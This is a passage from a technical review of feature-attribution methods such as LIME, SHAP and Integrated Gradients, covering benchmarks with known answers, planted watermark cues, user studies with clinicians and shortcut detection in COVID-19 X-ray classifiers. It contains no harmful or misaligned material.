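LIME, run here without a penalty, was perfect on the weighted sum. In a separate test, none of the three methods gave credit to features that had no effect on the predicted probabilities, which agrees with the mathematical results on ignored features. LIME's errors appeared when the function was not linear. *Regional Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that LIME has difficulty identifying the locally important features of a known piecewise function.

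Lee and colleagues also trained networks on the same data. The errors were generally larger, which they attribute to the networks not learning the intended functions exactly. Knowing the function also helped them find a software fault. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity at a baseline, had an error of 62.9 on the features that had no effect. They traced this to how Captum normalises the scores, and the error was zero with the correct procedure.

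A model-based reference can still favour one method over another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Their reference score is the change in the network's output when a feature decreases by one step. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the gradient scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64 and LIME 0.56, the lowest of six methods.

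The gradient's success is unsurprising, because the change over a tiny step is almost the definition of a gradient. Take f(x) = x1² + x2 at the input (1, 1). Lowering each feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.0199 and 0.01, so x1 should get about two thirds of the credit, as it does with the gradient. Replacing each feature with zero changes the output by 1 both times, so the two should share the credit equally, as they do with Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zero. Both references describe the model correctly, but the first measures its sensitivity to small changes and the second measures the effect of setting a feature to zero.

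Whether LIME or the gradient does better also depends on the measure of agreement. On images of bird silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that the gradient scored higher than LIME on similarity, 0.38 to 0.29. On a measure of whether the important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.93 and the gradient 0.50, no better than chance. LIME's superpixels separated the bird from the background well, but its scores didn't show which parts of the bird mattered.

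These tests vary the function but not the correlation between inputs, so they provide little evidence about the Bank Underground result. Carmichael and Scheirer's tests are more relevant because they used real tables, including house prices and credit records, with models that are sums of separate terms. The reference answer is what each term adds to the prediction. The error is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of scores are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. On the tables, SHAP's error was never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

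Exact interventional Shapley values would mathematically have zero error, even with correlated columns, once the comparison allows for each term's average, as Carmichael and Scheirer's does. LIME's errors are harder to interpret because Carmichael and Scheirer had to multiply its weights by the feature values to get contributions. If a term is a curve, a slope times a value can be far from what the term adds, even when LIME has credited the right feature.

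They were surprised that SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values, did worse than SHAP, with errors of 0.11 and 0.21 on the two house-price models. But when the reference attributions are taken from the model's own terms, the credit that conditional values give to correlated features counts as error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats the same behaviour as an advantage, because in a simulation with a known linear function, only the conditional score credited a feature that was informative about the target through its correlation with another feature.

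## Experiments with planted cues in images and text

People mostly use attribution maps to explain real photographs, not artificial images of T shapes. Experimenters can make their tests more realistic by adding a planted cue, such as a watermark, to real photographs or texts. They decide how the cue relates to the target, and they can measure how strongly the trained model responds to it. A good method should highlight a cue that the model relies on and give little credit to one that it ignores, but a method can pass either test and fail the other.

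### The watermark on the horse photographs

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier whose classes included horses and cars. Maps made with LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. The team concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on the watermark. In their title, they compared such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners. Researchers have long cited this result as proof that attribution exposes shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues argued similarly for LIME, using a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

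The maps highlighted an informative watermark, but they might have highlighted an uninformative one too. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection:

- Confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark.
- Balanced: half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- No watermark: none of the pictures has it.

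They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, which here is the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training pictures | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
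| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks relied on the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped being informative. They did worst on the balanced pictures, probably because the watermark then pushes a random half of the pictures towards "dog" and disrupts the ranking. Without watermarks, all the pictures shift towards "cat", which disrupts the ranking less.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test picture, with and without the watermark, using five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a close relative that estimates Shapley values), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which alters the gradient on its way back through the network much as Guided Backpropagation does. They took the absolute values of the scores and divided the average in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. The watermark covers 12% of the picture,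 so a ratio of 2 means that it gets 24% of the credit. The table shows the average ratios for cat pictures.

| Method and test picture | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, with watermark | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, without | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| LRP (αβ variant), with watermark | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| LRP (αβ variant), without | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
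| Edge detector, with watermark | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Edge detector, without | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (R²), depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training data explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks that had never seen a watermark raised the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, but those networks gave the watermark the most credit. The results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions.

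The edge detector doesn't use the network, yet it gave the watermark about as much credit as Integrated Gradients did. One LRP variant, with the same settings as in 2019, highlighted the watermark even in networks trained without one. A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it, though the horse classifier may well have relied on its watermark.

### How much did the networks use the watermark?

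Clark and colleagues conclude that visible structure drives the scores and that what the model has learned has only a minor effect. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the second is less certain because the experiment controls how informative the watermark was in training, not how much each network's output responds to it.

Networks that had never seen the watermark still responded to it, and their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test pictures had it. The AUROC of the balanced networks fell much less (89.2 to 88.6), presumably because they had learned to ignore the watermark or subtract it. If the scores followed what the networks use, the watermark should get the least credit in the balanced networks, and it did, though the differences are small. Every test picture existed with and without the watermark, so comparing the outputs directly would have shown how much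 the watermark mattered to each network.

Dropping the signs may also have hidden a real difference. Suppose that a watermark raises four black pixels from 0 to 1, and that two linear models have different weights on these pixels:

| Weights on the four pixels | Effect of the watermark on the output | Sum of the Integrated Gradients scores | Sum without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
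| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The watermark changes the first model's output but not the second's, yet their maps are identical once the signs are removed. The signed scores from Integrated Gradients do distinguish the two models because, by completeness, adding the watermark changes the sum of the scores over the whole picture by exactly as much as it changes the output. The warning therefore applies most clearly to unsigned maps.

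### Credit for bright pixels

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the credit given to its area. Integrated Gradients changed in the same way, except in the networks trained without watermarks, where the watermark made no visible difference. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the watermark extra credit.

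Integrated Gradients has the same problem here as with the black ball. With a baseline of 0, a bright watermark is far from the baseline under the usual pixel encoding and close to it when the encoding is reversed.

Clark and colleagues found the same thing in a second study, which varied the lightness of whole pictures. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and coded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded pictures relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 96.8 on confounded pictures to 64.3 on balanced ones. But four of the five methods gave lightness more credit in bright test pictures than in dark ones, regardless of the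 training data.

Much of this follows from the Integrated Gradients formula. The average lightness was one third in the darkened pictures and two thirds in the brightened ones. With a baseline of 0 and equal slopes, the method therefore gives lightness scores twice as large in the brightened pictures. These scores are correct as a comparison with black, but they don't show whether the network learned to classify by lightness.

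Deconvolution was the exception. As a user would hope, it gave lightness slightly more credit in both dark and bright pictures, and only in the confounded networks.

Clark and colleagues didn't test LIME or SmoothGrad. Neither method multiplies its scores by pixel values, so the explanation for the bright pixels doesn't apply to them. SmoothGrad could still mark the watermark's edges, since its maps still showed some edges in the randomisation tests. LIME gives no credit of its own to a watermark that the model ignores, although superpixel borders may trace the watermark's outline.

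### Finding a cue that the model relies on

Earlier experiments did include LIME and SmoothGrad. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network classified 97% of them correctly.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps with a reference map that gave all the credit to the background. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, SmoothGrad scored 0.63 and LIME 0.59, while random maps scored almost zero. A second reference raised the scores to 0.83 for SmoothGrad and 0.88 for LIME, but it weights the background by the method's own map of the background without the animal, so it partly compares each method with itself. They concluded that the methods can diagnose this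 kind of fault.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues object that the reference may be wrong. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it could classify the animals alone and the backgrounds alone. A map that gives some credit to the animal might therefore be correct.

In one experiment, researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the original content no longer helped to predict the label. Then they altered every picture that had one of the two new labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or changing its brightness. A model that uses only the bird can't do better than chance, so high accuracy proves that the model detects the alteration.

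Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For those 70, they measured the share of total credit, ignoring signs, that fell inside the altered region. They expected almost 100%, but none of the five methods, which included LIME and SmoothGrad, came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture.

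However, 100% may be too much to ask. To tell whether someone has brightened a region, it helps to know how bright the rest of the photograph is:

inside the region = brightness of the photograph + alteration

outside the region = brightness of the photograph

The difference between the pixels inside and outside the region is the alteration, so the pixels outside are suppressors, like x2 in x1 − x2. If a network uses them, its map should show that. Zhou and colleagues assume that relying on uninformative features harms performance, which isn't true of suppressors. This objection is weaker for a watermark with a distinctive shape, which a network can recognise without using the pixels around it.

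The design by Zhou and colleagues does correct another mistake by counting every area that an alteration could have affected, whether or not it did so in a given picture. A correct map may highlight an area with nothing in it. For example, if pictures of one class have a watermark at the top and pictures of the other class have one at the bottom, a network can decide by checking whether the top is empty.

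### Networks with weights set by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. It was still always right when shown only the shapes near the edge, but was right half the time when shown only the central shapes. A benchmark that required credit for both shapes would have given a lower score to a map that correctly credited only the shape near the edge.

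They therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network receives a picture with four coloured patches, counts the pixels of each colour and reports the most common colour. For each target colour, it checks the red, green and blue values of every pixel with

C(r, g, b) = max(0, I(r) + I(g) + I(b) − 2)

where I is 1 if a value matches the target exactly and falls to 0 one step above or below it. Every pixel in the patches affects the result, so the correct map is known. Zhang and colleagues graded the methods with an F1 score, which combines the share of the credit that falls on relevant pixels with how fully the map covers those pixels. A method needed at least 0.5 to pass.

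LIME's result depended on how it divided the picture into superpixels. It failed with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm. With quickshift, the default, it scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and it also passed with SAM, a neural network for segmentation, scoring 0.6. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the actual background colour, a nearly black grey.

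Zhang and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, but its formula implies that it would do badly. If a network's output is the number of pixels of one colour, then near a pixel of exactly that colour, the output falls equally fast whether the red value goes up or down. These opposite slopes cancel when SmoothGrad averages them, so the expected score is zero for every pixel that the network counts. SmoothGrad can therefore completely miss a feature that the network uses, although trained networks seldom respond to such a narrow range of colours.

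Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check removal tests. They built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. The deletion test's ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.61 with the correct ranking in the first version and 0.47 in the second. For the insertion test, which starts from a blank picture and adds pixels back, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

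### Credit for a cue that the model does not rely on

A method that highlights every visible object would find many planted cues, so the experiments also need models that don't rely on the cue. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 100,000 pictures from ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with every combination equally common. They trained one network to recognise the object and another to recognise the scene.

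Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level, while the second network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The pasted object should therefore get much more credit in the first network than in the second. Among the attribution methods, GradCAM showed the largest difference, followed by SmoothGrad, which was ahead of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

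Yang and Kim then looked at the scene network alone, where a pasted object should get less credit than the piece of scenery it covers. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on this test, so smoothing had improved the contrast between networks but not the comparison within one. They did not test LIME.

In a last test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed any of the network's outputs. For over 80% of the pictures, most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient gave the area much more credit once the dog was added, which Yang and Kim call false credit. But a dog can leave the output unchanged because its pixels have opposite effects that cancel. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, which discards the negative effects and leaves a net gain. A viewer would still be wrong to think that the dog as a whole had influenced the prediction.

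Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured both kinds of error with the same cue. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They classified a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if this happened to fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

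The table shows how closely SmoothGrad's maps of pictures with the tag matched a reference map that highlights only the tag, measured by SSIM.

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Normal model | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

SmoothGrad's results are almost the same in both rows, although the first row alone suggests that it finds the tag. A user with a single map could therefore hardly tell whether the model relied on the tag. Some of the similarity between the map and the reference may come from areas that are empty in both, but that doesn't help to separate the models either. Guided Backpropagation matched the reference best both when the model relied on the tag (0.76 to 0.88) and when it didn't (0.61 to 0.81). None of the methods tested, which did not include LIME, reliably revealed that a model relied on the blur, even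 when the testers knew what to look for.

### When the tester does not know the cue

An engineer who suspects that a particular watermark affects a model's predictions can compare the predictions for pictures with and without it, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and doesn't need an attribution map. Attribution would be most useful for cues that nobody has thought of, but these may not appear in the pictures the engineer inspects.

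Adebayo and colleagues therefore took pictures without the tag and compared the maps from models that relied on the tag with those from normal models. SmoothGrad's maps had an SSIM of 0.33 to 0.41, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. They conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault. This seems right even though the maps differ, because a user usually has only one model, and a map of a hand without a tag gives no hint that a tag would change the prediction. To interpret the difference, one would also need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

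In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned that the model might rely on a spurious cue. For models that did rely on one, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not people had been warned. SmoothGrad made people more doubtful, but only moved the median to the middle of the scale. The only group that clearly rejected these models, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

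The earlier user study, from 2020, had a somewhat better result. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells such classifiers. With SmoothGrad, the median answer was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the faulty model. A whole background is also easier to notice than a small tag. For other faults, such as accidentally reset weights, participants judged the model mainly by its wrong predictions and hardly used the maps.

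*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to the 2022 study with a more hopeful subtitle, which states that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown cues. It also proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation.

### Why the verdicts differ

The 2020 and 2022 studies by Adebayo and colleagues reached opposite conclusions largely because the second added normal models. The 2020 background test used only a network that relied on the background, so a method that always highlighted backgrounds would have passed it. The 2022 test would have exposed such a method, because its maps would have been equally similar to the reference for both kinds of model.

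Studies also differ in what they mean by "unused". Clark and colleagues call the watermark uninformative because of how they distributed it in training, but a network may still need to subtract it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the cue moves pictures into another class. This is closer to the definition of a used feature, but a cue can change the output without changing the class. We can be certain whether a cue is used only in networks with weights set by hand. High scores on the watermark in Clark and colleagues' balanced networks are therefore weaker evidence that an attribution method misdescribes the network's function than high scores on the tag in the normal models of 2022.

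LIME's mixed results may depend on the shape of the cue. It passed in *AttributionLab* when the superpixels fitted the coloured patches. Many of the alterations used by Zhou and colleagues, such as a change of hue, don't have natural borders like those of the patches, so a superpixel, which gets a single score, can easily contain both altered and unaltered pixels.

### Planted words

Words have no brightness or edges, so a map of a text can't follow visible structure as an image map can, but the other problems remain. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues planted cues in text for *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found that a method's success depends on the task, the cue and other properties of the dataset. Rick Wilming and colleagues built GECOBench (2025), a benchmark of texts with controlled gender information. Clark and colleagues list it among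 the studies in which attribution methods gave credit to features outside the reference answer.

A small calculation with LIME shows why the type of cue matters. Suppose a text contains the planted words A and B, LIME drops each word with probability one half, and all perturbations have equal weight. The model outputs 1 if its rule holds and 0 otherwise.

| The model's rule | Score of A | Score of B |
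|---|---|---|
| The text contains A | 1 | 0 |
| The text contains A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The text contains both A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The text contains A and, later on, B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LIME identifies the right words every time, and the other words get an expected score of zero. But the scores are identical under the last three rules, even though those rules would give different outputs for many new texts. Deleting a single word would not change the output under the second rule, so a test that removes one word at a time would wrongly suggest that neither A nor B matters.

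A rule based on a missing word is even harder to explain with LIME. If the model outputs 1 for every text that does not contain the word A, it still outputs 1 when LIME drops words from a text without A. Every word in that text therefore scores zero, and A has no score because it isn't there. In a photograph without a watermark, the pixels where the watermark would have been can at least receive credit.

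## What people conclude from attribution scores in practice

A user study can show whether attribution scores change people's judgement, but it can show that the change is an improvement only if the researchers know independently what the model does. In the best-known study of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues knew because they had deliberately built a bad classifier.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

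Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

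| | Without explanations | With LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that explanations can help people notice a shortcut, but some of the improvement may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. The paper describes no comparison group that looked again without LIME's explanations.

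The students also never saw explanations of a classifier that ignored the snow, so a method that always highlights the background could have lowered their trust just as much. Snow is easy to see, as were the backgrounds in the 2020 user study by Adebayo and colleagues, so the result provides little evidence about less visible cues.

### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Two other experiments in the LIME paper had an independent measure of success. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version of the classifier that sorts posts into Christianity and atheism, after removing many misleading words by hand. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Choosing by held-out accuracy alone would therefore have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

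People recruited online, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts, compared explanations of two versions of a model on six posts. Each explanation showed up to six words. Most people could tell which version would do better in the real world. They did best with LIME when an algorithm chose posts that covered many of the important words. They also did well with a much simpler method that deletes the most influential words one after another, so the success was not specific to LIME.

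In the other experiment, participants marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. After three rounds of less than four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen.

This worked because the participants could guess that words such as "Posting" would not help on other data, which the training data could not show. The same procedure could do harm if a word that looks irrelevant is a suppressor, but testing the retrained classifier on outside data would reveal the mistake.

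### Heat maps and radiologists

Doctors can compare a classifier's attribution maps with their own reading of an X-ray more easily than they can retrain the classifier. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested how well such maps match radiologists' markings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays, and a separate group outlined them again to show how much experts differ. The researchers compared maps from seven attribution methods, though not LIME or SmoothGrad, with the first set of outlines.

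GradCAM generally did best, but its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% worse on average than the second group's, and the highest point of its map fell inside the outlined area 29.4% less often. It had the most trouble with small or irregular findings. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% better than the second group's. Coarse maps may explain some of the gap, since GradCAM produced a 14 by 14 grid for images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels.

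The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is harder to interpret. The classifier detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's highest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The classifier may have relied on something else that is common in patients with such devices, or the map may have been wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match can't distinguish between these explanations:

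| | Map shows what the model uses | Map does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the diseased tissue | Match | Match or mismatch |
| Model uses something else | Mismatch | Match or mismatch |

A user might therefore reject a good model because its attribution map is inaccurate. The table also shows why a map that matches the disease doesn't prove that the model uses the disease. A map that follows visible structure may highlight a white patch in the lung even if the model relies on the hospital's marker in the corner of the image.

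Suppose that half of all models use the disease and half use a marker. If the map highlights the diseased area for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, seeing that area highlighted raises the probability that a model uses the disease from 50% to only 56%. If the map highlighted that area for only 5% of the second group, the probability would rise to 95%. A radiologist who has seen maps from only one model can't know which case applies.

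Even a correct attribution map shows where in an image the model detected a feature but doesn't identify the feature. If the map highlights a collapsed lung, the model may have detected the collapse or the drain that doctors inserted to treat it.

Correlated inputs can also make a good model look wrong. Haufe and colleagues point out that suppressors often don't match an expert's expectations. For example, an accurate model might count hay fever as evidence against flu because hay fever is another possible explanation for sneezing. A doctor who knows that hay fever doesn't protect anyone from flu might then distrust the model.

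### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Attribution helped find a real fault in 2020, when many researchers were training networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier with similar data. Its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The team suspected shortcuts for this reason, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where they worked.

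The classifier did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here the negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

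DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test what the maps suggested. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative one. To control for the disturbance that any edit causes, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

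These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps. DeGrave and colleagues chose their attribution method partly because they believed it was guaranteed to credit important pixels and no others. But a pixel with a score of zero can still matter, and a highlighted letter might have had only a small effect. The maps were useful for choosing which of the many differences between the sources to test.

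Attribution scores also helped with a problem that testing on other hospitals' images can miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or back, in images from either dataset. If sex or beam direction was associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could use it as a shortcut without losing accuracy.

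Other shortcuts would be hard to see on any map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. These networks showed that sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays. Both properties belong to the whole image, so a map has no particular region to highlight.

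### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one attribution method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most looked at which features had the top scores, in what order and with what sign. For example, one checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan decisions. In the Bank Underground simulation, the order of the features was often unreliable when they were correlated.

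Another participant would have trusted a model's rejection of a loan application if the explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the rejection, but not if it showed bankruptcy counting against the rejection. But the second explanation could be correct if the model also uses the credit score. Among applicants with the same low score, those whose score is low because of an old bankruptcy may be safer than those who have recently missed payments.

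Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on criminal records, credit applications, news texts and photographs. Sarpong and Commey summarise the comparison with a single median correlation, but the results varied widely. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the superpixels similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels. On criminal records, SmoothGrad agreed with the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input. The methods in each pair have similar formulas and can share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

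In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies, 12 of whom had also given interviews, looked at five pairs of conflicting explanations. When they saw a conflict, they chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when people want to find out whether a model does something unexpected.

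The paper's introduction reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to settle disagreements between explanations. The figure represents 12 of the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their work. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear approach. The other two proposed measuring how well an explanation fits the model.

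### Recent reports from medicine

Clinicians may want explanations for reasons other than checking a model. In a 2019 survey cited in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), they saw explanations as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". In interviews summarised in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), clinicians preferred importance scores because they could read them at a glance without knowing how SHAP or LIME works. The same paper repeats a warning that both methods often struggle with highly correlated biomedical signals. Readers who don't know how the scores are produced are unlikely to notice this problem.

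Ratings of usefulness can't detect wrong attribution scores, because a clear chart of wrong scores might be rated as highly as a chart of correct ones. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists each reviewed three patient cases. They rated overall SHAP rankings 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and LIME 3.1, and criticised LIME as too technical.

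The clinicians also gave a rating of 4.2 to statements like the claim that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce a patient's risk by 15%. One comment praised these statements as guidance for counselling patients. But the 15% is a change in the model's output, and Haufe and colleagues consider it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the real outcome. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, similarly warns that a feature with a high SHAP score may be a proxy for something unmeasured rather than a cause.

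Doctors can misread the scores even if they only want to know about the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who plots the SHAP scores for age across many patients, sees them rise and concludes that the predicted risk rises with age. Suppose each extra decade raises the predicted risk by 3 points in patients without chest pain during exercise and lowers it by 1 point in patients with it. If three quarters of patients have no such pain, the interventional Shapley value for age rises with age in both groups. For a patient with chest pain, it rises by 0.5 points per decade, but the score for chest pain falls by 1.5 points, so the predicted risk falls by 1 point.

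*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of text models, produced a more favourable result for attribution. It used short descriptions of patients, some containing alarming words that had no bearing on how urgent the case was. LIME and the other methods mostly gave these words little credit. The alarming words made up 12% to 19% of the top-ranked words, compared with about 25% in a random ranking. Between 50% and 52% of LIME's top words came from the sentences that did matter, compared with about 33% at random. However, these figures cover only cases that the models classified correctly, so they leave out the cases where an auditor would most need the scores, those in which an alarming word led to the wrong decision.

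## Methods that try to correct for correlation

A doctor can misread a high score for a suppressor even when the score describes the model correctly. Researchers have tried to prevent such mistakes by changing how a method computes its scores, which inputs the model learns from, or which perturbations the model receives. The resulting scores measure different things, and most of these corrections require more knowledge of the data than LIME or SmoothGrad does.

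| Correction | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | Which features vary with the model's local response in real data? | Many real examples near the input |
| Whitening | What does a model trained on decorrelated inputs use? | Correlations between all features, and a new model |
| cc-Shapley | Which features are informative about the target once collider bias is gone? | A causal graph |
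| LIME with realistic perturbations | How does the model behave on plausible inputs? | A model of the data distribution |
| One score per group | How much does the model depend on these features together? | A choice of groups |
| Direct queries | What does this particular change do to the output? | A precisely defined change |

### PatternLocal

The linear activation pattern gives suppressors a score of zero, but it works only for linear models. Gjølbye and colleagues extended it to single predictions of non-linear models in three steps:

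1. Explain the prediction with LIME or a gradient method, which gives each feature a local weight wj.
2. Apply these weights to real training examples, which gives each example a surrogate output ỹ = Σ wj·xj. Examples close to the input count more.
3. Regress each feature on ỹ across these examples, and use the slope as the feature's score.

With a ridge penalty λ, the result is

score of feature j = cov(xj, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ)

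where the covariance and variance include the proximity weights. The real examples in step 2 supply the correlations that LIME's perturbations lack.

In the paper's main example, s1, s2 and d are independent with mean 0, and the features are

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

The target is the sign of s1·s2. The third feature contains only noise, but a good model needs it to clean up the other two:

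f(x) = (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3) = s1·s2

The gradient of this function is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). If s1 = 2, s2 = −1 and d = 0.5, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor gets the largest score. With these weights, the surrogate output for any example is

ỹ = −(s1 + d) + 2·(s2 − d) + 3·d = −s1 + 2·s2

The noise d cancels out, so ỹ is uncorrelated with x3 across the whole dataset, and PatternLocal gives x3 a score of zero. It still credits x1 and x2, which are informative only together.

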